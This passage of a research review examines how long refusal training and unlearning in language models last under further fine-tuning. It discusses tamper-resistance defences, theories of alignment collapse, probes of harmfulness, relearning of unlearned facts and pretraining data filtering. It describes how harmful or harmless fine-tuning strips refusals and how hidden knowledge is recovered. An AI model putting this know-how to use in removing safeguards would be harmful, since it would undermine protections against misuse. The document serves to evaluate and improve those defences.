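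Zhang and colleagues' two styles of safety training fail the check because their ranges of harmful-response rates do not overlap. The model trained on stock refusals started at 77.4%, which is higher than the 60.6% at which the explanation-trained model ended. The explanation-trained model's loss was 5.5 times as large in percentage points and 3.7 times as large in log-odds, but without overlap, some other scale would make the two losses equal or reverse which is larger.

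Even the ranking of models at a single checkpoint is sure to stay the same across scales only if researchers average first and rescale afterwards. Suppose model A complies with one request 1% of the time and with another 59% of the time, while model B complies with them 20% and 36% of the time. Model B has the lower average rate, 28% against 30%. But if a researcher converts each rate to log-odds before averaging, model A has the lower score, −2.12 against −0.98, because the log-odds scale gives much more weight to the difference between 1% and 20%.

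## Refusal and alignment training measured over time

Some developers give a chat model extra training before release to make its refusals harder to remove. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen such defences and sorted them by aim. Anchoring defences are meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from progressing, while self-destruction defences let it progress but are meant to make the model useless in the process. All fifteen prepare the model for a limited attack, such as a small disturbance of the weights or a short simulated round of harmful training, and nothing enforces the protection after release. The researchers therefore expected the protection to wear off as training continued, and tested six of the defences.

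Four of the six are anchoring defences. Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations. VAA disturbs the weights instead and gives more attention to the safety examples the model currently handles worst. SAM-unlearning, which the researchers adapted from work on hazardous knowledge, unlearns harmful replies under similar disturbances. Booster simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the progress made in that step. The other two, CTRAP and SDD, are self-destruction defences. CTRAP also simulates a harmful step, then trains the resulting model to respond to ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text on unrelated subjects, in the hope that reversing this will damage its ability to follow instructions.

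### Seventy-two defended runs

The researchers applied each defence to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They then put every defended model and its undefended counterpart through the same harmful training at three learning rates, for a total of 72 defended and 12 undefended runs. Each run lasted 3,375 steps, or three epochs. At 21 checkpoints, they measured harmfulness as the average StrongREJECT score over 1,000 harmful requests, and capability as the average accuracy on four general tests. The learning rate was zero on the first step, so the first checkpoint shows each model before the harmful training changed it.

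All 72 defended runs ended more harmful than they began, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1 (range 0.022 to 0.520). The table gives some of the results at the highest learning rate.

| Run | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
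| VAA on Qwen3 | | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | 0.047 or less | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |
| All six defences on Llama-3.1 | | 0.515–0.527 | | |
| Undefended Llama-3.1 | | 0.528 | | |

VAA on Zephyr is the main exception. Its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any checkpoint or learning rate, and it must have started at 0.047 or below, since every run rose by at least 0.022. The defence also lowered Zephyr's capability at release from 0.664 to 0.425. This probably isn't the whole explanation, even though a weaker model might be worse at writing harmful replies, because Llama-2 with Vaccine started at a similar capability (0.451) and still became harmful.

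In some other runs, the model became more harmful and less capable together. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped to about chance level on four-choice questions. A tester who saw only the peak and the last checkpoint could mistake the fall in harmfulness for a partial recovery of safety. CTRAP on Zephyr did not work as intended. Capability fell by only 0.073 while harmfulness rose by 0.493, so whoever did the training would have had a harmful model that still worked.

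### How much was delay

The average rise of 0.372 doesn't show what the defences contributed, because the chat models' original safety training was wearing off at the same time. Unlike most interventions, the defences are meant to slow the loss of an existing effect. A defence can work without changing the release score, and calculating the retained share would then mean dividing by an initial effect of about zero. The gap between the defended and undefended curves at each checkpoint is a better guide to what a defence contributes.

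Zloczower and colleagues note a gap in harmfulness at release only for Zephyr. The undefended Zephyr model and the one with SAM-unlearning were already more harmful than the other five, so any later advantage of those five is partly an initial effect. The defended models differed more in capability than in harmfulness. On Zephyr, CTRAP had lowered capability by 0.09 and VAA by 0.24 before any further training began.

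By the end of training on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the gap was between 0.001 and 0.013 for every defence, so hardly any protection remained. The defences mostly delayed the rise in harmfulness, and only briefly. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model, so the delay was under 1,125 steps. Shorter delays are hard to measure from these checkpoints. Later in the run, each checkpoint comes after about 47% more steps than the one before, so a difference between 720 and 1,050 steps could fall between two of them.

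A curve that levels off late in one of these runs is also weak evidence that the remaining protection would last, because the learning rate was scheduled to shrink as training proceeded. If it fell to zero, as is usual with such schedules, the last third of the steps supplied only about 6% of the run's total learning rate, and any model would have changed little over those steps. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between defences could also be due to chance.

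### Loss in the first few steps

The learning rate took 337 steps to peak in these runs, so they are a poor guide to how quickly refusals can weaken. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the weakening can be almost immediate. They cite He, Xia and Henderson (2024) as finding that refusals dropped sharply within five steps when Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were trained on ordinary instructions. Springer and colleagues' own experiments don't test this second-hand figure, because they compare scores only before and after training.

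Those experiments do show that models with similar starting scores can differ greatly in persistence. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, started at 1.24 and 1.11. After a small set of weights was added to each model and trained on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen3 scored 3.63 and Llama 1.10. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but 2 of their 28 results, including this one for Llama, are 0.01 below the starting score.

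Their main contribution is a theory of how the loss begins. They assume that alignment depends on a few directions in the space of weights, along which small movements do a lot of damage. Harmless training at first moves the weights almost at right angles to those directions, but the curvature of the training loss bends the path toward them. The distance moved along the sensitive directions then grows with the square of the training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance:

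early damage ≥ constant × (training time)⁴

If damage grows at exactly this rate, doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. The curve would look flat and then suddenly steep, even though the model had not changed abruptly. The result applies only to an early stretch of training, whose length is unspecified, and it describes the probability the model assigns to aligned replies, not its rate of harmful compliance.

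In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets and tested 40 of the runs after 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps. In 22 runs, harmful compliance eventually rose by at least 10 percentage points. The median rise in these runs was 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200. Doubling the training from 25 to 50 steps therefore doubled the rise, whereas fourth-power growth would have multiplied it by 16. Any fourth-power phase either ended before the first test or was too small to show in a compliance rate.

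About four fifths of the median rise had happened by step 50. The falling learning rate may explain some of the later slowing, though much less between steps 50 and 100 than towards the end.

Starting rates of harmful compliance also varied, and they poorly predicted how much refusals weakened. Across all the runs that weakened refusals, the rate rose from 24% to between 46% and 92% for Ministral-8B, and from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% for Llama-3.1-8B when only added weights were trained. Qwen3-30B-A3B also started at 0.7%, but the same kind of training raised its rate only to between 11% and 22%.

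### What the model still recognises

When a model refuses less, it may have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but no longer act on the difference. The refusal rate alone doesn't show which, so Cao and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. They fitted the probes on each original chat model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions.

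They took readings at two places in the text: at the last token of the user's request, and at the last token before the reply begins, which belongs to the formatting that hands the turn to the model. For each place, they calculated how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were, relative to their spread, and divided this by the same quantity in the original model. A value of 1 means that the original separation is intact. These are the medians for the 22 runs with weakened refusals:

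| Steps | Rise in harmful compliance | Separation at the end of the request | Separation just before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 9 points | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 18 points | 1.01 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 20 points | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 22 points | 1.02 | 0.45 |

At the end of the request, the separation stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the reply, the median separation was 0.38 in the 84 models whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in the other 54. The separation just before the reply tended to be lower in models whose compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87).

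The surviving ability to recognise harmful requests may not come from refusal training, so it does not show that the training persists inside the model after its effect on behaviour has faded. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained models already encode whether a request is harmful, so a model without refusal training might give the same reading at the end of the request. Refusal training more likely adds the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, and the readings just before the reply suggest that this step weakened.

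Some of the change just before the reply is unrelated to safety. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also lost separation there, falling to 0.58 in the models with weakened refusals and 0.72 in the others. When Cao and colleagues fitted new harmfulness probes to the fine-tuned models, separation in the weakened ones was 0.67 instead of 0.38, so training had partly rearranged the information rather than removed it. They also note that a probe shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it. The near-perfect readings at the end of the request depended partly on the source of the test requests. On requests from other sources, the weakened models kept a median separation of 0.84.

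The internal reading changed before behaviour did. After 25 steps, the median separation had completed about nine tenths of its eventual fall, while compliance had completed only about two fifths of its rise. This fits the earlier example in which each request has a margin that shrinks before the model starts to comply.

Requests evidently differ in how fast their margins change, not only in where they start. If every margin shrank at the same rate, the requests that started closest to the threshold would fail first, and the original model's score just before the reply would predict which requests a fine-tuned model complies with. But that score's median accuracy was only 0.45 to 0.68 across models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for the fine-tuned model's own score.

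### Reversion towards pretraining

Why should harmless data weaken refusals at all? Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, so they treat training as the compression of several datasets at once. The pretraining dataset is vastly larger than the alignment dataset. When a small third dataset arrives, their theorem says roughly that

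worsening on alignment data ≈ (size of pretraining data / size of alignment data) × worsening on pretraining data

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, with alignment as the weaker spring. The same force stretches both, but the weaker one stretches further.

Ji and colleagues expect a stronger initial effect to fade faster, so that the more deeply a model has been aligned, the faster it reverts under reverse training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises their experiments the same way, saying that models trained on more aligned data performed better at first but deteriorated faster when they then trained on the opposite kind. Larger models declined faster at the start and more slowly later.

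The theorem doesn't obviously imply this prediction. A larger alignment dataset makes the ratio in the formula smaller, so alignment should lose less relative to pretraining, like a stiffer spring. The theorem also treats the three datasets as if the model had trained on them together, so it doesn't account for the order of training.

A faster decline is also weak evidence of lower durability, because a stronger effect can lose more points while keeping the same share of its initial size, as in the earlier example of two effects that both halve. The evidence would be stronger if the more deeply aligned model ended up less safe than the other.

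### A direction set by training history

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) also attributes reversion to earlier training, but describes the cause as a direction in the model's internal representations. On this view, the large early phases of training establish the model's dominant behaviour, and later alignment moves the model a relatively short distance away from it. Further training, even on harmless data, then tends to move the model partly back along the same line.

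The researchers estimated this direction from the model's training history and measured how closely the changes during fine-tuning followed it, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In their main experiment, the cosine was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Squaring it gives the share of the squared movement along the direction, which rose from about 18% to 42%. That is far more than random movement would give, but more than half of the squared movement was still in other directions.

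They then blocked movement along the direction during training. Harmfulness after 100 steps was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss on the new task. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation. However, the final cosine was −0.21, so the model had moved somewhat in the opposite direction, which may account for some of the improvement.

The account predicts where a model will drift but not how fast, so it makes no definite prediction about how quickly a stronger initial effect would fade. If alignment moves a model further, the model has further to return, but it could return at any speed. The researchers don't claim that their direction is the only one that matters for safety.

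### Rebound and driving forces

Huang and colleagues offer an account that does give a rate. It splits the push in their formula from the previous section into a driving force, which depends on the new training data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current behaviour. In the simplest case, where a reply is one word and training on one word doesn't affect the others,

change in score ≈ learning rate × p × (1 − p) × (driving force + rebound force)

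rebound force = −p × A + (1 − p) × B

Here p is the probability of an aligned reply, and A and B measure how narrow the model's aligned and non-aligned replies are. Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible replies within each kind. It is 1 if the model always gives the same refusal and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. The driving force is positive if the training data overlap more with the model's aligned replies than with its non-aligned ones, and negative if they overlap less.

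The formula implies that a stronger initial effect meets a stronger rebound force, but whether it fades faster depends on the scale. With A and B both at 0.5 and no driving force, the values are:

| Aligned replies | Rebound force | Change in score, as a multiple of the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.30 | −0.048 |
| 90% | −0.40 | −0.036 |
| 99% | −0.49 | −0.005 |

The middle column is also the change in log-odds, again as a multiple of the learning rate, and it grows with the initial effect. The last column gives the change in ordinary probability, which peaks when a little under 80% of replies are aligned and then shrinks because of the factor p × (1 − p). Huang and colleagues' theory therefore agrees with Ji and colleagues' prediction in log-odds but contradicts it in probability for very safe models.

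"Rebound" is a slightly misleading name, because the force opposes whichever behaviour currently dominates rather than pulling the model towards pretraining as such. If the new training data match what the model already writes, the two forces in the formula cancel exactly and the model does not change. The rebound force should also undo bad behaviour as readily as good. Huang and colleagues tested this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad advice makes a model misbehave much more broadly. A small amount of training on good advice quickly reversed the misalignment.

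The main safety experiment started with pretrained models that had been only lightly trained to follow instructions. It trained them on safe replies for different lengths of time, then on unsafe replies. Safety quickly fell back to its original level, however long the safe training had lasted. This was a severe test because the second round directly taught the opposite behaviour. Plaut's agents, which kept 84% of their safety gain by Plaut's measure, faced a much milder test.

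The theory's most useful prediction concerns the narrowness of safety training data. Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe replies to the same requests: one fixed refusal, ten refusal sentences, ordinary safe answers, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. The more varied sets produced safer models. Models trained on the narrower sets also lost safety faster from the same starting level during further training, even when that training used harmless everyday instructions.

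In this experiment, the stronger initial effects lasted longer, the reverse of what Ji and colleagues' account would suggest. The two findings can both be right, because extending the same training and making the data more varied strengthen an effect in different ways. Huang and colleagues describe their experiments only as consistent with the theory, because they could not measure the forces themselves in models of this size.

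### A trace after the behaviour returns

Huang and colleagues added a third training stage to test whether reversing safety training returns a model to where it began. They trained models on safe replies for up to 1,024 steps, then on unsafe replies until the safety score returned to its original level, and finally on safe replies again. To make the comparison fair, they searched the second stage step by step for a checkpoint whose score was within half a percentage point of the original or had already passed it.

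The models regained safety faster in the third stage when the first stage had lasted longer. The same happened with emergent misalignment and with training to write positive or negative film reviews. The models' earlier training affected how they learned even though the initial effect had disappeared by the usual measures, with both the remaining effect and the retained share at about zero before the third stage began.

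Huang and colleagues also looked for the trace directly. They took the matched checkpoints, before the third stage, and measured the probability that the model gave to each token of the safe replies from the first stage. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three random seeds and converted from log probabilities to typical probabilities per token.

| Steps of safe training in the first stage | Average log-probability per token | Typical probability per token |
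|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | −1.380 | 25.2% |
| 128 | −1.148 | 31.7% |
| 256 | −1.106 | 33.1% |
| 512 | −1.072 | 34.2% |
| 1,024 | −1.044 | 35.2% |

All five models had about the same safety score, but those with a longer first stage still assigned higher probability to the safe replies. The order was the same for every seed. For emergent misalignment, the models with earlier training also stayed above the original one (about 11% to 12% per token, against 10%), but the figures didn't rise steadily with the length of the first stage.

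The jump from 25.2% to 31.7% is hard to interpret, because the original model had been through neither stage. The unsafe replies answered the same kinds of request as the safe ones, so training on them could have made the vocabulary of both more familiar. A model given only the unsafe training would have been a better baseline. The further rise from 31.7% to 35.2% is stronger evidence of a trace, since all of those models had been through both stages. Some of that trace may be of style and wording rather than safety, because another model had written all the safe replies.

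Reversion towards pretraining doesn't by itself explain why models with the same score should differ according to their history. Huang and colleagues propose that reversing the behaviour restores the overall balance between safe and unsafe replies, but not the probabilities within each kind. A model can go back to complying as often as before while the particular refusals it learned remain more likely than other refusals, and new safety training can then build on that remaining difference.

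A trace like this can be undesirable. In the emergent misalignment experiment, the first stage taught the bad behaviour and the second was the safety intervention. The intervention reduced misbehaviour to its original rate, but a few steps of renewed training on bad advice fully restored the bad behaviour.

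## Unlearning measured over time

If unlearned knowledge comes back under further training, the unlearning may have hidden it without removing it from the weights, or the model may have learned it again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with the help of a question: did the World Health Organization begin in 1948 or 1949? The answer is 1948. Imagine that it had been 1949 and that the model had read 1949 everywhere in its training data. If unlearning had removed the fact, the final weights would look the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. As a formula,

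I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A fact is hidden, but still there, if the model no longer gives the answer while its weights still depend on it.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so researchers often use how quickly knowledge returns as evidence. A hidden fact should need only a little training to reappear, since only a removed fact has to be learned from scratch. Deeb and Roger point out that this reasoning lacks a baseline, so if accuracy recovers in 50 steps, it is hard to say whether that is fast or slow. Some unlearning methods also slow down all fine-tuning, which delays the knowledge's return without removing any of it.

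### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger's own test measures which facts return rather than how fast. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, divide the facts at random into five parts of 157, retrain the model on four parts, and test it on the fifth. The facts are meant to be independent, so learning the 628 in the first four parts shouldn't help the model guess the rest. If accuracy on the fifth part rises after retraining, those answers must still have been in the weights.

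Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B with three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and hazardous-knowledge questions without the overlapping items. They unlearned the facts with RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, setting the strength of each method so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

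Their measure compares the unlearned model with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts / original model's accuracy on held-out facts

The rate was at least 88% for every method. Even when unlearning was strong enough to begin destroying the model, no method came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining.

A model with no knowledge of the subject still gets a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing, so the recovery rate isn't one minus the retained share. Suppose the original model scores 65% after retraining. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of 57%, and complete removal would give a recovery rate of 38%, not zero. Measured from the 25% guessing level, a score of 57% represents about four fifths of the original knowledge.

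The 88% is now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, Xiao and colleagues ran the same test on computer security, biology and the dates of events. When they combined their minor-component method with MLP Breaking and CIR, accuracy after retraining was 41% to 55% of the original model's accuracy, compared with 78% to 95% for plain RMU. Guessing would give 37% to 43%. These ratios are not strictly comparable with the 88%, because they use the original model's score from before retraining. But the large difference from RMU was measured within the same experiments.

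### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger also used a fourth dataset, of invented people with random birthdays. They had to fine-tune the model on it before they could test unlearning. Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the paper, that the dataset's first version contained duplicate names with different birthdays. After they corrected this, retraining no longer recovered the held-out birthdays. Unlearning seemed to have removed facts learned by fine-tuning, though it had failed to remove facts learned in pretraining.

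If this holds generally, benchmarks built on invented facts make unlearning look more durable than it would be for real hazardous knowledge. That would affect several results in earlier sections, including Chen and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies. Roger warns that the evidence comes from a single dataset, although the result was consistent across several runs.

The cause is uncertain. A commenter on the post suggests that random birthdays are easy to remove because they are unconnected, so the model stores each one separately. A respondent points out that the exact years of historical events are nearly as unconnected, yet they came back about as readily as the exam subjects did. The respondent instead favours the explanation that fine-tuning changes a model only shallowly and is easy to reverse. On that view, the birthdays were easy to remove because the model had only just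 learned them.

### Directions that recover at different speeds

Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause of fragile unlearning in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. When Llama-3.1-8B processes the forget set, its activations vary widely along a few directions and very little along the others. Xiao and colleagues think the high-variance directions carry features that many texts share, such as topic and grammar, while the low-variance ones carry details of individual texts. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the high-variance directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along low-variance directions.

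Their theory gives the speed of reversal. For a direction with variance s², after T steps of relearning,

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × s² × T)

where c is a constant that depends on the learning rate, among other things. This is the exponential return described earlier, with the variance of the activations setting its rate. Another of their theorems implies that unlearning moves the activations along each direction by an amount roughly proportional to s. High-variance directions therefore receive most of the change and also lose it fastest.

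Take two directions, one with ten times the variance of the other. The high-variance direction receives √10, or about 3.2, times as much of the change, which is 76% of the total. If c × s² is 0.02 for that direction and 0.002 for the other, relearning reverses these shares:

| Steps of relearning | High-variance direction | Low-variance direction | Total change reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | 10% | 50% |
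| 100 | 86% | 18% | 70% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% | 83% |
| 500 | 100% | 63% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 86% | 97% |

A single decay rate would describe this badly, as it would the earlier mixture of fast-fading and slow-fading groups. Half of the total is gone after 50 steps, and 17% is left after 200. A researcher who tested only at 50 steps might assume a half-life of 50 steps and expect just 6% to be left after 200. Nearly all of the remaining 17% is in the low-variance direction, where the half-life is 347 steps. A researcher who tested only late checkpoints would therefore find the unlearning about seven times as durable as the first 50 steps suggest.

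The theory depends on several assumptions. It treats the activations as a linear function of the weights, which is reasonable only while the weights change little. It assumes that a training step on one text shifts the activations for every other text in the same way, which is exactly true only for infinitely wide networks. It also requires a constant learning rate and relearning texts that share their high-variance directions with the forget set. Finally, the formula describes activations rather than the answers that a test measures.

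Xiao and colleagues add a second argument, which implies that part of the effect is permanent, whereas under the formula all of it eventually disappears. Low-variance directions hold details of single texts, so the training signals from different texts should mostly cancel out along them, and even unlimited relearning on related material would not restore the original values. The two predicted curves could look the same for hundreds of steps, so distinguishing them would require a long run.

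An experiment supports the distinction between the two kinds of direction. For computer security, Xiao and colleagues' method keeps unlearning away from the 32 most dominant directions. When they kept it away from 32 middling or 32 random directions instead, the initial unlearning was stronger, but relearning reversed a larger share of it. Assuming relearning would not have changed the original model's score, the model retained 82% of the effect with their method, 54% when they excluded middling directions and 53% when they excluded random ones. For biology, where they excluded eight directions, the shares were 91%, 84% and 81%. Avoiding the dominant directions therefore seems to matter in both subjects, but less in biology.

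### Sentence form and the return of forgotten names

How much unlearned material a model recovers also depends on the texts used for further training, and even harmless texts can bring some of it back. Researchers had mostly explained this by similarity of topic. For example, a model that has unlearned a novel might recall passages after training on descriptions of its characters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark that seemed to confirm this explanation and found that much of the evidence resulted from when the models were tested.

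The benchmark had compared texts of high, medium and low relevance after one epoch each. The sets differed in size, so larger sets got more training steps. Recovery of the unlearned knowledge also rose and fell during training, and a single test at the end could miss its peak. Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps, tested after each step and recorded the highest score. Most of the advantage of relevant texts disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler brought back about as much knowledge as texts about the books did. Taking the highest score should inflate the results for all three sets by similar amounts, because each set was tested the same number of times.

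Yoon and colleagues then compared topic with sentence form. Their model had been fine-tuned on facts about 200 invented authors and had then unlearned ten of them. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given facts such as a place and date of birth. One set of further training data asked other questions about the same ten authors. The other used the same wording as the test questions to ask for the full names of different authors. They measured similarity of form by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, with 1 meaning identical. The set with the same wording scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the set about the same authors scored 0.23.

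Training on questions with the same wording but about different authors brought back more forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, even though only the questions about the same authors contained their names. For example, after 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, a few steps of training on the same wording recovered forgotten names, while training on the same authors recovered none.

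Yoon and colleagues traced this to the answers' shared opening. Every answer began with nearly the same phrase, "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Unlearning made the phrase much less probable but had a weaker effect on the name. Further training on similar sentences restored the phrase, and the model then produced the name again. The low score after unlearning had therefore exaggerated how much the model had forgotten.

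The remedy was to have another model rephrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. The names then became improbable along with the phrase, and none of them returned after 50 steps of unlearning. Unlearning also took fewer steps, and the unlearned model kept more of its knowledge of the other authors.

The experiment gives good evidence that form matters when the forgotten answers all follow one pattern, but how much it matters for varied material is less clear. Yoon and colleagues also use similarity of form to explain the older benchmark, but the differences there are tiny, with the three sets scoring 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 on the Harry Potter test. The model also learned the facts about the invented authors in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results with birthdays suggest that such facts may behave differently from those learned in pretraining.

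### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to avoid the problem by keeping hazardous biology out of pretraining. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous texts. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. The weaker one used a small classifier to review flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

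The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model so that harmful text produces activations at right angles to the original ones. It also tested a version of circuit breaking that trained the model against deliberate disturbances of its activations. The knowledge test left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because choosing the longest option had been enough to score 46% on the original test. In a second test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

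Before further training, filtering and circuit breaking had similar effects. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the second test. Any large difference later would therefore be a difference in persistence.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained every model on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text for about 10,000 steps, testing them along the way. They averaged four runs per model, two that changed all the weights and two that changed only a small added set. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. When they trained the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles instead, the filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This comparison probably matters more for everyday use, since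 most customers would train on harmless text.

A filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, because it could read and reason about biology. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods complemented each other. No defence or combination of defences withstood further training together with such a passage. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent general tendencies, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency from almost any text.

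They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could easily run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. Their models were small, had no instruction training and started with only moderate knowledge of biology, so the results may not carry over to much more capable models.

### Knowing nothing and learning fast

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that a model with no information about a subject may still learn it quickly. Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a, that predicts a × x for an input x of either −1 or +1. The correct answer is x. When a = 0, the model predicts 0 for every input, so its output contains no information about the answer. But a single training step of the right size sets a to 1, which makes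 every prediction correct.

Information can also stay in the weights while its effect on behaviour fades. In another of their examples, a model with one weight starting at zero trains once on a hazardous answer, either −1 or +1, and then on a series of safe examples whose answer is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the hazardous example moves the weight to −0.1 or +0.1, and each safe example shrinks it by a tenth. After 20 safe examples, the weight is about −0.012 or +0.012. The model's prediction is then almost zero, but the weight's sign still shows exactly which hazardous answer it was trained on. Relearning that answer takes slightly longer than it would right after the hazardous example, even though no information has been lost, so relearning speed is an unreliable guide to how much a model still knows.

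Rosati and colleagues also retested two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, the strictly filtered and the unfiltered one. Different weights can give the same answers yet respond differently to training. The researchers rewrote each model's weights without changing its answers, then trained every version for 293 steps on hazardous-biology questions, with three random seeds. The table gives average accuracies and the median number of steps to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions.

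| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

With its original weights, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rewriting the filtered model's weights removed this difference on the training questions, and rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude at one point that the resistance reported for filtering is simply a product of how the weights are written.

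That goes further than their results. On held-out questions, which test knowledge better than questions the model has just trained on, the rewritten filtered model was still 6 points below the original unfiltered one. With only three seeds, both that gap and its narrowing from 14.7 points could be due to chance. The comparison also uses a filtered model rewritten to learn faster and an unfiltered one in its original form, even though anyone who could speed up one model could presumably try the same with the other. The 293 steps are also a small fraction of the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues used.

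Elsewhere Rosati and colleagues make the narrower claim that absence of information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning, and their examples do prove this. Filtering and unlearning may still slow relearning in practice, but a guarantee also requires showing how the model would respond to the training that others might apply.

### Recovered or learned again

The same difficulty affects relearning tests. A commenter on Roger's post imagines cleanly removing everything a model knows about Harry Potter. This might leave a hole of just the right shape, so that a little training on the books would quickly restore the knowledge even though none of it had remained. Rosati and colleagues' one-weight model is an extreme case of such a hole.

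The reply on the post is that unlearning offers little safety if the knowledge comes back so easily, since someone who wanted it could bring it back too. That is a fair answer for a developer who only wants to know the risk. A researcher trying to improve the method also needs to know the cause. If the facts are still stored in the model, the method has to remove them better, but if the model is just quick to learn them again, the method has to change how the model responds to training.

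Deeb and Roger's test can separate these causes if the facts are independent. Even if a model is ready to learn about international organisations, it can't infer from other dates whether the answer is 1948 or 1949, so if the held-out answer returns, it was still in the weights. The objection is stronger when the facts are related, as they are in a novel, because a model can then infer some of the held-out facts from the others.

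A rise in score may also come from better guessing. When O'Brien and colleagues further trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, which were not supposed to contain the right answers, the models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge test often rose. The researchers suspect that the models had become familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions.

A reference model helps to measure both fresh learning and better guessing. *UNO*, the study of image generators mentioned earlier, uses one in this way:

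relative recovery = rise in forgotten images from the unlearned model / rise in forgotten images from the reference model

Both models train on the same 20 forgotten images for 50 steps. A value of 1 means that the unlearned model relearns as much as a model seeing the material for the first time. The four unlearning methods that preserved image quality scored between 0.26 and 0.29 for the forgotten digit, but between 1.33 and 1.53 for male faces in the celebrity photographs. Whether a method seems to remove material or only hide it can therefore depend on what the material is.

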